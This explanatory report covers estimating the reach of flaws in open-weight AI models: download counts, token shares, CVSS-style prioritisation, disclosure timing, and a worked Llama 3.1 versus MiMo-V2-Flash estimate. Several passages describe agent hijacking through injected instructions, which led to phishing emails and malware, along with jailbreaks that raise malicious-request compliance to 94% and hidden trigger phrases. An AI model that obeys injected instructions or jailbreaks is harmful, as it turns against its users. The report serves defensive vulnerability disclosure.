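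|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2.0 million |
| 3 | 78% | 3.9 million |
| 10 | 99% | 5.0 million |

When a flaw can do serious harm in a single answer, such as dangerous medical advice, the estimate should count every user who reaches the model at least once. The simple formula could underestimate this number by a factor of up to 2.5.

Some products split a single task between models. In one version of the code reviewer that DoorDash tested, Kimi K2.6 reads each proposed change and lists suspicious spots, which a closed model then investigates. Because Kimi handles every engineer's code, the third factor should be 100% for this version, whatever share of the tokens Kimi processes.

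Outsiders can rarely work out these shares, so an advisory's author should ask the company, and the committees' letters are a useful model for the questions. In their letter to Airbnb (2026), the committees ask for the name and version of each Chinese model, what the company uses it for, and how much customer data it has processed each month. In the DoorDash letter, they also request any quantization, the hash of the files, and the monthly number of requests for each business function. They don't ask either company how many different people those requests came from. An advisory's author should add that question and expect some companies to ignore a request they would answer if it came from Congress.

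### Meta AI and Llama

Meta built its assistant, Meta AI, on its own Llama models and put it into Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In December 2024, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the assistant had nearly 600 million monthly users, and in May 2025 he said it had one billion.

These totals don't measure the reach of any particular Llama model. Meta released Llama 4 between the two announcements, so the May total may include many people who used a different model than the people counted in December did. A flaw in only one generation of Llama would have affected an unknown share of the people in either total.

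The figures are also too old to use in a warning written in late 2026. Luong cites reports from the second half of 2025 that Meta might keep its next flagship model, code-named Avocado, proprietary. If Meta AI has moved to a closed model, a newly discovered flaw in Llama would not reach the assistant's users, though it would still affect Llama's other deployments. An author should leave out the billion figure until Meta confirms which model the assistant runs.

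Even if Meta AI still runs on Llama, its users are easier to protect than their number suggests, because Meta operates the assistant and could replace a flawed model for all of them at once. People who use Llama through someone else's product are harder to reach with an advisory.

### Visits to chatbot websites

Web traffic is another way to estimate how many people use AI, and it doesn't depend on companies' own announcements. In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a study for the research organization RAND, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) estimated visits from 135 countries to the websites of major AI services. The study covered seven American services and thirteen Chinese ones, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026). Their combined monthly visits rose from 2.4 billion in April 2024 to nearly 8.2 billion in August 2025.

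Chinese services' share of visits rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. By August, American services had about 93% of visits, which left at most about 7% for Chinese ones. Yet in late July, Chinese models had overtaken American ones in Lambert and Brand's cumulative download counts.

These results are compatible because they measure different kinds of use. Visitors to DeepSeek's website use a chatbot that DeepSeek runs itself. An Airbnb guest who gets an answer from Qwen visits Airbnb, and a programmer can use Composer 2 without visiting Moonshot's website. The RAND study can therefore help estimate the audience of a developer's own chatbot, but not how many people use the developer's open weights elsewhere. Most of the visits are also irrelevant to a flaw in an open model, since they go to American services such as ChatGPT, which mainly run closed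 models.

Visit counts are an uncertain measure of how many people use a chatbot, even a developer's own. Someone who opens a chatbot every working day makes about 20 visits a month. If that were the average, 8.2 billion monthly visits would represent 410 million users, counting people who use several services more than once.

Web traffic also leaves out mobile apps. According to the research group Epoch AI, visits to ChatGPT's website grew about 1.5-fold between November 2024 and November 2025, while its weekly users roughly tripled. Epoch AI suggests that people may have moved to the app.

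Adding app users to web users can overcount people, because many use both. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* cites estimates from the analytics company Similarweb of over 550 million monthly users for ChatGPT's app and almost 500 million devices that visited its website in August 2025. The total could range from about 550 million people, if every web visitor also used the app, to as many as 1.05 billion, if nobody used both.

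### Products missing from the list

Estimates based on products can be too high or too low. Headline user numbers overstate reach because they include people who never use the affected feature. Undisclosed models lead to undercounting, because the estimate leaves out every user of a product that nobody has connected to the flawed model.

The three companies in the House report are a small and unusual sample. Bot Mutiny quotes the report's description of them as "illustrative, not exhaustive". Two became known because their executives talked about the models, and the third because a developer inspected its traffic. All three then faced a congressional investigation, which gives other companies a reason to keep quiet. The investigation also covered only Chinese models, so it doesn't show how many users a flaw in Llama or OpenAI's gpt-oss would reach.

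The model's developer may not know about these products either. Chesky told Bloomberg that Airbnb was not a customer of Alibaba (*Airbnb’s Chesky Says US is ‘Misunderstanding’ Use of Chinese AI*, 2026), and IANS reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid any Chinese model developer. A search of Alibaba's sales records would therefore not have found Airbnb. The chairmen want an "AI bill of materials", but that would help only with products whose makers provide one.

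The two errors may not cancel out. Suppose an author knows of three products with 60 million users in total, of whom 1.5 million use the flawed model. A fourth product, whose maker has never disclosed its model, has another 4 million affected users. If nobody uses more than one of the products, the true total is 5.5 million. Counting every user of the three known products gives 60 million, about eleven times too many, while counting only their affected users gives 1.5 million, just over a quarter of the true figure.

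The careful calculation is still better to publish, as long as the advisory presents the result as the number of users in known products. The advisory should list those products, with the date and source of each user figure, so that readers can correct outdated entries or report missing products. Before publication, the author can also ask hosting companies which of their customers send requests to the flawed model.

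## How the number affected sets the priority of a warning

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. In September 2025 it published the weaknesses of three DeepSeek models alongside figures on their adoption. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the results.

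CAISI tested whether malicious instructions could divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

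*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's own service. The weaknesses CAISI found are therefore in the weights, and they probably affect anyone who runs an unmodified copy.

Reach matters more for the hijacking than for the jailbreak. The main victim of a hijacked agent is the person or company it works for, so the harm grows with the number of deployments that let the model read outside material and operate other software. A jailbreak mostly helps the person who writes it to harm somebody else. A criminal who wants help with malware needs only one copy of R1-0528, so the number of other users makes little difference, and warning them wouldn't stop the criminal.

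### Growth without a level

A 1,000% increase makes a figure 11 times as large. NIST's summary gives neither the starting nor the final number of downloads, so they could have gone from 1 million to 11 million or from 100 million to 1.1 billion.

According to a news report on the evaluation that MEXC republished, Qwen's downloads grew by only 135%, yet Qwen was approaching Meta's all-time total. A developer that goes from 10 million to 110 million downloads grows by 1,000% and adds 100 million, while one that goes from 150 million to 352.5 million grows by 135% and adds 202.5 million. Measuring growth from January also makes DeepSeek's increase look larger, because R1, its first worldwide success, came out that month.

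*Latest open artifacts (#15)* (Lambert and Brand, 2025) explains that the adoption chart in CAISI's full report adds up all downloads from Hugging Face over time. The chart puts OpenAI first because it includes GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Lambert and Brand's own totals were very different because they counted a narrower selection of models and filtered out outlier downloads, which exceeded 10 million for one small Qwen model. A cumulative total also doesn't fall when people stop using a model. If every DeepSeek deployment had shut down in August, the September total would still have been about 11 times January's.

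Ticong reports that DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries through OpenRouter within four weeks of its release, or about 3.5 million a day. At the request rates assumed in the OpenRouter section, that many queries could come from about 700,000 chat users or only about 5,800 programmers using coding agents.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that, a month after release, Moonshot's model had 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Comparing models at the same age, as the Relative Adoption Metric also does, removes the advantage of older ones. But Kimi K2 Thinking is far too large for a home computer, while one version of gpt-oss runs on a good one, so the low count doesn't rule out heavy use through hosting services.

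In its AI Action Plan, the US government asks CAISI to track the adoption of foreign models and the state of international competition. Growth is a reasonable measure for that, but these adoption figures were not meant to set the priority of a warning. CAISI also does not always publish findings on weaknesses and adoption together. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers the model's capabilities and cost but has no figures on hijacking, jailbreaks or downloads.

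### Target Distribution in CVSS version 2

Software security has a longer record of trying to combine severity with numbers affected. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates bugs from 0 to 10. Version 2, from 2007, let each organization adjust a bug's score for its own systems, partly through a metric called Target Distribution. Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky, in *A Complete Guide to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 2.0*, give the formula, which in shorter notation is

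adjusted score = (A + (10 − A) × P) × T.

A is the bug's severity, adjusted for factors such as whether a fix exists and how much the organization depends on the affected system. P, which ranges from 0 to 0.5, is the potential for physical or economic damage. T is the weight for Target Distribution, the share of the organization's systems that have the bug.

Their example is a 2002 bug that let attackers crash the Apache web server. For an organization that especially needs its servers to stay available, A is 8.3. With the highest value for P, the part in brackets is 8.3 + 1.7 × 0.5 = 9.15. The table shows this value multiplied by each weight, along with the rating that the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) uses for version 2 scores.

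| Share of systems with the bug | Weight (T) | Adjusted score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectively 0% | 0 | 0.0 | Low |
| 1–25% | 0.25 | 2.3 | Low |
| 26–75% | 0.75 | 6.9 | Medium |
| 76–100% | 1.00 | 9.2 | High |

The same bug can get any rating, depending only on how common it is in the organization. Its score triples if it is on 26% of the organization's systems instead of 25%. These cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary. CERT/CC's *Target Distribution* gives a version of the metric that ends the low band at 15% and the medium band at 49%, which would move a bug on 20% of systems from low to medium.

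A low weight also limits the score to at most 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, however dangerous the bug is. Suppose a hospital runs the vulnerable server on 8 of its 400 machines, all in intensive care. That is 2% of its systems, so the bug scores at most 2.5.

When someone asked about this problem on a mailing list, krymson (2011), in *Re: cvss questions*, suggested leaving Target Distribution alone and raising the damage value to compensate. This would barely help in the Apache example, because going from the lowest to the highest damage value raises the score only from 2.1 to 2.3. krymson also suggested scoring life-critical systems separately from the rest, which works much better. If the eight intensive care machines count as their own group, the whole group has the bug and the score is 9.2, though the score then depends on who defines the group.

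Even without these problems, Target Distribution would not measure a model's reach, because it covers only one organization's systems. Applied worldwide, it would hardly distinguish between models. If 140,000 of 20 million deployments had a flaw, the share would be 0.7%, which falls in the gap between "effectively 0%" and the low band.

FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, dropped the metric in version 3 in 2015. Organizations can instead change the individual ratings behind a bug's score to reflect protections or weaknesses in their own systems. For example, if a firewall cuts a server off from the internet, they can rate an attack from outside as harder. The score now describes the danger to an affected system regardless of how many such systems there are, which answers krymson's objection. NIST's 2012 scoring system for software features that attackers can misuse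 included a metric similar to the one FIRST dropped, called "Local Vulnerability Prevalence".

### What security teams use now

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) lists the "number of customers impacted" among the factors outside the scope of CVSS. Organizations may still consider it when they decide what to fix first. This version also has optional metrics that add information without changing the score, and three of them are useful for flawed models.

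"Automatable" records whether an attacker can automate every step of an attack on many targets. A hidden trigger in a model on exposed Ollama servers would qualify, because a program could find the servers, check which models they hold and send the trigger phrase. "Value density" records how much an attacker gains from a single success. FIRST contrasts one person's email program with a central email server. For models, the equivalent contrast is between a programmer's laptop and a service with half a million users, and an analyst can use the metric to distinguish them without counting deployments.

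The third, "Provider Urgency", lets suppliers add their own rating, from clear through green and amber to red. FIRST considers the last supplier before the customer best placed to give it. For a flaw in Kimi K2.5 that affects Composer 2, that supplier would be Cursor. Moonshot may understand the flaw better, but Cursor knows what its customers use the model for.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a bug in the next 30 days. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of bugs that attackers have already exploited, and federal civilian agencies must fix those by set deadlines. Dark Reading's *CVSS 4.0 Offers Significantly More Patching Context* recommends using both with CVSS. Neither depends on how many machines have the bug. Both also cover only bugs with an identifier in CVE, the international catalogue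 of known vulnerabilities, and most flaws in a model's behavior have none.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University developed, replaces the score with a decision tree. In CISA's version, an analyst records whether attackers are exploiting the bug, whether they can automate the attack and how much control the bug gives them. The analyst also rates "mission prevalence" and the effect on public well-being. The answers lead to a decision ranging from "Track" (fixing the bug on the normal schedule) to "Act" (fixing it as soon as possible).

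Despite its name, mission prevalence rates how much an organization's essential work depends on the affected system, not how many systems are affected. The eight intensive care machines would get the highest rating, although Target Distribution gave them a low weight. Security teams now prioritize warnings mostly by the importance of the affected systems and the likelihood of an attack, rather than by the number of systems affected.

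For flawed models, this approach should not treat a lack of known attacks as a reason to delay a warning. A model that recommends wrong drug doses, for example, harms people without any attacker.

### Reach in rules for AI

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems. The form has separate fields for severity and prevalence, which is a rough estimate of how often the flaw would appear across deployments. A high prevalence doesn't by itself mean that many people are affected, because that also depends on how much people use the model:

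failures per day = requests per day × share of requests in which the flaw appears.

A model that fails once in 1,000 requests and receives 10 million requests a day fails 10,000 times a day, while one that fails once in ten requests but receives 50,000 a day fails 5,000 times. The person who reports a flaw can measure the failure rate by testing but usually can't see the traffic, which a host can. A report should therefore give the tested rate separately from any guess about reach.

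The warning should also state which requests the rate applies to. CAISI's 94% applies to malicious requests with a jailbreak, so multiplying it by all 97.5 million queries would give far too high a count. If one query in 100,000 were of that kind, the model would receive 975 of them in the four weeks and answer about 917.

The EU's AI Act instead uses the number of customers to help decide which developers have extra duties. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must, among other things, assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can add other models based on the criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's market. The Act presumes that it does if the model is available to at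 least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of registered end users is another criterion, but the annex sets no threshold for it.

The 10,000 figure suits closed services, whose customers have accounts. Companies can download DeepSeek's or Qwen's weights without registering with the developer, so a widely used open model may have few registered business users. Meta asks people for contact details before they download Llama from its Hugging Face pages, so it has something closer to a register, and whoever writes an advisory could ask Meta to email the people on it. A count of businesses is also a poor measure of how many individuals a model reaches. Ten services with 500,000 users each would count as ten business users, a thousandth of the threshold.

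The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly concerned the timetable for high-risk AI systems and did not propose a new threshold. But the Commission can update Annex XIII through delegated acts, so anyone who relies on the threshold should check the current text. The threshold was never meant as a cutoff for warnings, and a flaw in a model with 200 business users may still need an advisory the same day.

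### Should a count decide what comes first?

Ranking warnings by the number affected is practical because severity alone leaves too much urgent work. According to README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed*, more than half of the roughly 25,000 software vulnerabilities disclosed in 2022 had high or critical base scores, which is about 34 a day. A team that can investigate only five a day does better to choose those in the most widely used software than to choose at random.

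Harm also tends to grow with the number of users. If a flaw gives each user the same chance of injury, ten times as many users means ten times as many expected injuries. A warning about the more widely used model will then prevent more harm for the same effort, as long as a similar share of operators act on it.

The main objection is that the available counts measure users poorly. In the first section's example, a count of a million requests was compatible with anything from 2,000 to 5 million deployments. Counts are also easy to manipulate. A bot probably made most of the 5.3 million pulls of one little-known database tool, and a company could inflate a rival's downloads to draw attention to a flaw. A developer who wants a flaw to look unimportant can reset the count by moving the model to a new repository.

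Another objection is that the number of users doesn't reflect what they use the model for. For example, the same flaw could affect both a shopping assistant and the hospital group mentioned earlier, which downloaded the weights once.

| | Shopping assistant | Hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 5 million | 30,000 |
| Chance of serious harm per user per day | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |
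| Expected cases of serious harm per day | 0.05 | 0.3 |

The hospital group should get the warning first, although it has less than 1% as many users. The shopping assistant would need 30 million users to match the hospital group's expected harm. If the author knows that the assistant has between 2 and 5 million, a more precise estimate isn't worth the time because it can't change the order.

This is more an argument for better information about use than against counting, since the calculation includes the number of users. But the calculation works only if somebody knows about the hospital, and a team that sorts flawed models by downloads may never check who uses them.

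It is better to give every severe flaw a short first check, whatever its count, than to let high counts raise a flaw's priority but never let low counts reduce it. With limited staff, that rule doesn't work, because moving one flaw up the queue moves the others down. In two hours, someone could ask the publisher and main hosts about sensitive uses and search public code for the model's name, so checking twenty severe flaws a month would take 40 hours. Counts could then help set the order of the remaining work, with less risk that a flaw affecting a hospital waits behind one affecting a popular toy.

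### Urgency and audience

Another response to the dispute is to use severity to decide how quickly to warn people, and reach to decide whom to warn, through which channels and how publicly.

| | Few deployments, mostly known | Many deployments, or an unknown number |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe flaw** | Phone or email each operator the same day | Contact hosts and the largest products the same day, and prepare a public advisory |
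| **Mild flaw** | Put a note on the model's page | Add notices from hosts and runner developers at their next regular update |

This division works well for the hospital. A severe flaw in a rarely downloaded model gets a quick response, and the low count only means there may be fewer people to call. The division also limits the damage from a manipulated count. If a bot inflates the downloads of a model with a mild flaw, the hospital gets a few unnecessary notices rather than an emergency.

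When serious harm is very rare per user, the urgency of a warning has to depend on the number of users as well as on severity. Suppose a flaw leads to one death a month for every 10 million users. A model with 1,000 users would be expected to cause one death in more than 800 years, while a model with 100 million users would be expected to cause ten a month. The harm to each person killed is equally severe, but the second case is more urgent.

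The growth rate also matters to a warning's priority, although it can't show how many deployments exist. If the number of deployments is growing by 5% a day, it will almost double in two weeks. If growth had been steady, CAISI's figure for DeepSeek would mean that total downloads doubled about every ten weeks. A notice on the model's page takes little work and reaches new adopters before they install anything, so a fast-growing model should get one early, even if the estimate of existing users isn't ready.

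Severity should set a warning's minimum urgency. The warning's author can shorten the deadline because a model has many users or is spreading fast, but shouldn't extend it because a counter shows a small number.

### When there is no fix

Publishing a flaw is harder to justify when operators can't install a corrected version. In version 2 of CVSS, Mell and colleagues multiply a bug's score by 0.87 if an official fix exists and by 1 if none does, so a bug without a fix scores about 15% higher. Organizations use that score to decide how urgently to protect their own systems, but it doesn't measure whether publishing the flaw will protect more people than it endangers.

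Suppose researchers find a phrase that makes a popular model ignore its instructions, and nobody has corrected weights. Operators can still switch to another model, filter out the phrase or stop the model from using other software. An advisory would lead some of them to do so, but it would also tell attackers that the flaw exists. Let a be the share of deployments that the advisory protects, and k the factor by which it multiplies the risk of attack for the rest. Publishing reduces the expected number of successful attacks if

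(1 − a) × k < 1.

If publishing a warning leads 60% of deployments to take precautions and doubles the risk for the others, the number of attacks becomes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 times what it was, a fall of 20%. If only 20% take precautions and the risk triples for the others, the number becomes 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 times what it was.

The total number of deployments doesn't appear in the condition, because it multiplies the harm equally with and without publication. A model's popularity is therefore not a reason by itself to publish or to keep quiet, although it makes a wrong choice more harmful. The number of operators who will act matters more, and it depends on how well the author can reach them.

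For a flaw that needs no attacker, such as giving wrong drug doses, k is 1 and a warning helps as soon as anyone acts on it. k is also close to 1 if attackers already know the method. Nobody could withdraw DeepSeek's weights, but CAISI used a common jailbreak, so publishing the results probably taught attackers little.

When k is high, private warnings should come first. In the first section's example, ten services had 5 million of the 5.28 million affected users. If all ten take precautions before publication, only 280,000 people still depend on a public advisory. That advisory can name the affected versions, give their file hashes and explain the precautions without printing the phrase. Attackers have the same files as everyone else and can still search the weights for the phrase, but this takes more skill than copying it from a web page.

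A flaw becomes harder to keep secret as more organizations learn about it. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that none does is 0.99ⁿ for n organizations, which is 90% for 10, 37% for 100 and less than 1% for 500. Private warnings therefore suit a model whose users depend mostly on a few large services. If hundreds of companies each run their own copy, whoever issues the warning should prepare the public advisory before contacting them and be ready to release it the same day.

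Even if a warning has few recipients, its author should set a publication date at the start. CERT/CC normally publishes a vulnerability about 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a fix exists. Without a date, operators that the author doesn't know about could keep using the model indefinitely, and others could adopt it without learning of the flaw.

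## Two flawed models compared: a worked estimate

The proxies count different things, and only some of them lead to anyone an author could write to.

| Proxy | What it counts | What inflates it | What it misses | Names to contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads | Requests for certain files | Restarts, test pipelines | Private copies, other hubs | Only if the publisher collects them |
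| Ollama pulls | Fetches from Ollama's library, by an unpublished rule | Update scripts, bots, several sizes in one figure | Other runners, files from elsewhere | None |
| Internet scans | Exposed servers | Changing addresses, honeypots | Everything behind a firewall | Network addresses |
| OpenRouter tokens | Text that hosted models process | Coding agents | Local use, direct sales by hosts | Hosts |
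| Listed derivatives | Models whose uploaders named the base model | Conversions, abandoned experiments | Unlabeled models | Uploaders' accounts |
| Dependency scans | Public projects that name the model | Tests, tutorials, forks | Private code | Maintainers |
| Product user numbers | People who use a product | People who never use its AI feature | Products with undisclosed models | The company |

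Suppose that in early December 2026 researchers found the same serious flaw in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta released in July 2024, and in MiMo-V2-Flash, which Xiaomi released in December 2025. The flaw is hypothetical and the choice of models implies nothing about their safety, but the counts are real. The two models test the proxies in different ways because Llama 3.1 8B is small enough to run on a good laptop, while MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters and most people have probably used it through a host.

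### The counts and their dates

All dates in this table are in 2026.

| Proxy | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MiMo-V2-Flash | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads, 30 days | 9,964,625 (January 31) | 442,000 (April 15) | Llama |
| Hugging Face downloads, all time | 152.4 million (May 23) | At most about 3.8 million (May 23) | Llama |
| Ollama pulls, all time | 116.5 million for all sizes of Llama 3.1 (June 27) | No library entry known | Llama |
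| Share of tokens among OpenRouter's top ten open models | None (January) | 27.2% (January) | MiMo |
| Tokens per week on OpenRouter | Some, total unknown (November 26) | 90.8 billion (June 9), presumably none after June 17 | Llama since June 17 |
| Listed derivatives | 2,831 fine-tunes (July 2) | Total unknown | Probably Llama |
| Hosts on OpenRouter | 4 (November 26) | 1 (June 15), presumably none after June 17 | Llama |

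Several of these figures are many months old, so anyone writing a real advisory should recheck the live counters on the day of publication.

Llama's monthly download count comes from *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct* (2026), a post on a personal website that copied the number from Hugging Face. In March, the hosting company Featherless AI showed an unlabelled 6.2 million beside the same model in its catalogue, *Llama 3.1 Models*. This is probably also Hugging Face's download count, in which case monthly downloads had fallen by more than a third in six weeks. Anyone who mistook it for Featherless AI's own traffic would wrongly treat it as a second, independent measure of Llama's popularity.

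The 442,000 figure for MiMo-V2-Flash appeared on Xiaomi's Hugging Face account page, *MiMo-V2-Flash Series*. The all-time figure of 3.8 million is only an upper limit. It is the download count of the tenth model on Lambert and Brand's May 23 list of the ten most-downloaded models with over 250 billion parameters, and MiMo-V2-Flash isn't on that list.

The Ollama figure appears in *llama3.1:8b-text-q6_K*, a page for one compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter model, but it is almost certainly the total for the whole Llama 3.1 family. The family's main Ollama page, *Meta Llama 3.1*, had 110.9 million pulls on April 17, and Ollama listed 114.1 million on May 9. Pulls rose by about 145,000 a day between those dates, then by about 49,000 a day until June 27. People are unlikely to have lost interest in a two-year-old model that abruptly. A program that stopped pulling the model, or started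 pulling it less often, would better explain the slowdown.

The number of listed fine-tunes, 2,831, has errors in both directions. It comes from basecompute's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct*, which offers 4-bit and 8-bit builds of Meta's model for Apple computers. Hugging Face lists these builds as fine-tunes although they are only conversions, so the count probably includes other conversions too. The list can also omit exact copies. Positron AI's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* has weight files byte-for-byte identical to Meta's, but its only listed base model is Llama-3.1-8B, the pretrained model behind the Instruct version.

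Hugging Face also hosts derivatives of MiMo-V2-Flash, including a re-upload under another account and a set of quantized versions. Internet scans don't help compare the two models, because the largest published scan took place in 2025, mostly or entirely before MiMo-V2-Flash came out, and it counted all Llama models together.

### What happened to MiMo's traffic

MiMo's token count is the figure most likely to mislead someone reading this report in December. OpenRouter showed 90.8 billion tokens a week for the model on June 9. On June 15, OpenRouter listed only one host for the model and announced that it would become unavailable on June 17.

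According to Xiaomi's *Model Deprecation*, Xiaomi began answering requests for MiMo-V2-Flash with a newer model, MiMo-V2.5, on June 18, and from June 30 the old name produced an error. In October, Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.5 with MiMo-V2.6-Flash in the same way. The hosting company Novita AI (2026) had already removed MiMo-V2-Flash from its shared service on June 5 but let customers keep the model on private GPUs.

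The users who accounted for those 90.8 billion tokens have therefore stopped using MiMo-V2-Flash, unless they now run a private copy. They may still be using a model with the same flaw. According to vLLM's *MiMo-V2.5*, a guide to running the newer model, Xiaomi built that model on the MiMo-V2-Flash backbone and added parts for images and sound. Xiaomi would have to confirm whether MiMo-V2.6-Flash also started from those weights.

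Xiaomi updated its hosted MiMo-V2-Flash early in the year without changing its name (Xiaomi, 2026). Two versions scored 78.3 and 86.0 on the same creative writing test, a large enough difference to suggest that Xiaomi had trained the model further. So a flaw in the files on Hugging Face may not have affected everyone who used the hosted version.

### Deployments as a range

We estimate the number of deployments as D = C / (f × r), where C is the 30-day download count, f is the share of deployments that fetched files from the developer's own Hugging Face repository that month, and r is the number of counted requests per deployment. D includes deployments of exact copies and direct conversions, such as the versions in Ollama's library, but not fine-tunes. C is measured, but all values of f and r below are assumptions.

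For Llama, the middle value of r is 100. The gap between Hugging Face's raw total and Longpre and colleagues' cleaned total suggests an average of about 20 requests per user per day, so someone who loads the model on five days a month would make about 100. The low value of 20 corresponds to one day of use, and the high value of 500 allows for heavy traffic from test pipelines. The middle value of f is 0.2, because many people get Llama from Ollama or LM Studio, or keep their own copy.

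MiMo-V2-Flash's hardware requirements make a lower r hard to believe, though one would normally expect it for a model this large. vLLM's guide to MiMo-V2-Flash specifies four H200s (Nvidia data-center GPUs) or about 320 GB of GPU memory in some other form. With Llama's middle values, MiMo would have 442,000 / (0.2 × 100) = 22,100 deployments. At an assumed rent of $3 per GPU per hour, running one deployment for a 720-hour month would cost 4 × 3 × 720 = $8,640, and running all 22,100 would cost about $191 million. Few companies would pay that much to run a model themselves when they could buy its output for $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens.

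Most of the 442,000 requests must therefore have come from programs that never ran the model, or from a small number of servers that restart constantly. Automated tests may account for some, but developers have less reason to load the full model for a test because Hugging Face's *tiny mimo v2 flash* is a stand-in with only 2.34 billion parameters. Home users don't explain the requests either. Quantized versions need less memory, but mradermacher's set, *MiMo-V2-Flash-i1-GGUF*, had only 400 downloads in a month. MiMo's assumed values of r are therefore 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000. Without better evidence, this estimate uses the same f for both models.

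| Estimate | f (assumed) | r (assumed) | C / (f × r) | Deployments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, low | 0.5 | 500 | 9,964,625 / 250 | 40,000 |
| Llama, middle | 0.2 | 100 | 9,964,625 / 20 | 500,000 |
| Llama, high | 0.05 | 20 | 9,964,625 / 1 | 10,000,000 |
| MiMo, low | 0.5 | 10,000 | 442,000 / 5,000 | 90 |
| MiMo, middle | 0.2 | 3,000 | 442,000 / 600 | 740 |
| MiMo, high | 0.05 | 1,000 | 442,000 / 50 | 8,800 |

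The high estimate for MiMo is generous, since running 8,800 deployments around the clock would still cost about $76 million a month. The MiMo range depends more on the assumed cost of GPUs than on the download count, which would have led to a much higher estimate. Both counts are from the first half of the year. MiMo-V2-Flash has two successors, so some of its private deployments have probably shut down or switched models since April.

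### Which assumption matters most

The Llama estimate varies more with r than with f over these ranges. Raising r from 20 to 500 with f at 0.2 lowers the estimate from 2.5 million deployments to 100,000, while raising f from 0.05 to 0.5 with r at 100 lowers it from 2 million to 200,000.

The conclusion that Llama has more deployments than MiMo is about as safe as these data allow, because no combination of values in the table puts MiMo ahead. Even if Llama had only 40,000 deployments, MiMo would need more than that, which would cost about $350 million a month.

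The ranking by users is much less certain. MiMo's 90.8 billion tokens a week are about 13 billion a day. At the rates assumed in the OpenRouter section, they could have come from 1.7 million chat users or from fewer than 900 programmers with coding agents. If most of them were chat users who stayed with Xiaomi, and its current model inherited the flaw, this one service could have more affected users than all of Llama's small deployments in the middle estimate. (With an assumed two users each, 500,000 deployments have 1 million users.)

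If the current model doesn't have the flaw, only the private deployments of MiMo-V2-Flash and any remaining copies of MiMo-V2.5 matter. At an assumed 100 users each, the 740 deployments in the middle estimate have 74,000 users. Adding a flawed successor with 1.7 million users would make that number about 24 times as large, while f and r can each change the middle estimate only tenfold. The MiMo estimate therefore depends most on whether the flaw survived in the successor models, which no counter measures.

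### Adding and comparing the counts

The sum of Llama's downloads and pulls is not its total reach, because one deployment can appear in several counts. A company may try Llama on a laptop through Ollama, download the weights from Hugging Face for its servers, and send overflow traffic to a host through OpenRouter. The company would add to all three figures, and the host's own copy might add to the downloads again.

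Comparing two estimates seems safer than adding the counts, but agreement between them can be nearly worthless. Ollama's count for Llama 3.1 rose by 5.6 million in the 71 days to June 27, or about 2.4 million per 30 days. Assume that nearly all of these pulls were of the 8-billion-parameter size, that 5% of deployments pulled from Ollama in a given month, and that r was 100. The estimate is then

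2,400,000 / (0.05 × 100) = 480,000 deployments,

which is very close to the 500,000 from Hugging Face.

The match is weak confirmation because it depends on the choice of 5%. With 1%, the result would have been 2.4 million. Both estimates also use the same guess for r. If similar update scripts and test pipelines fetch from both services, and the true r is 500 for each, both estimates are five times too high and still agree.

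The same caution applies to the ranking table, where Llama leads in most rows. Its leads in downloads, pulls and derivatives have a common cause, since a small model is easy for people and programs to fetch, test and modify. Those rows are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Token counts have different errors, and MiMo ranked first by that measure in January.

### Tests to run before contacting anyone

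The author should first test four related models for the flaw: Llama-3.1-8B, MiMo-V2-Flash-Base, MiMo-V2.5 and the hosted MiMo-V2.6-Flash. The results determine whom to warn. If the test is a set of prompts, running it should take a day at most.

The two pretrained models matter because the flaw may have entered before the developers trained the models to follow instructions. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had 1,566,554 downloads in the month before July 26, and people have built their own fine-tunes on it. If it has the flaw, the advisory has to cover those fine-tunes too. MiMo-V2-Flash-Base had only 130 downloads in a month, so finding the flaw there would add few deployments, though it would help Xiaomi find the cause.

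### Private warnings

Meta is the first company to contact about a flaw in Llama. It can publish corrected weights at the same address and email everyone who gave it contact details to download the model from Hugging Face. The license also requires any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out to ask permission to use the model, so Meta should know whether any of them did.

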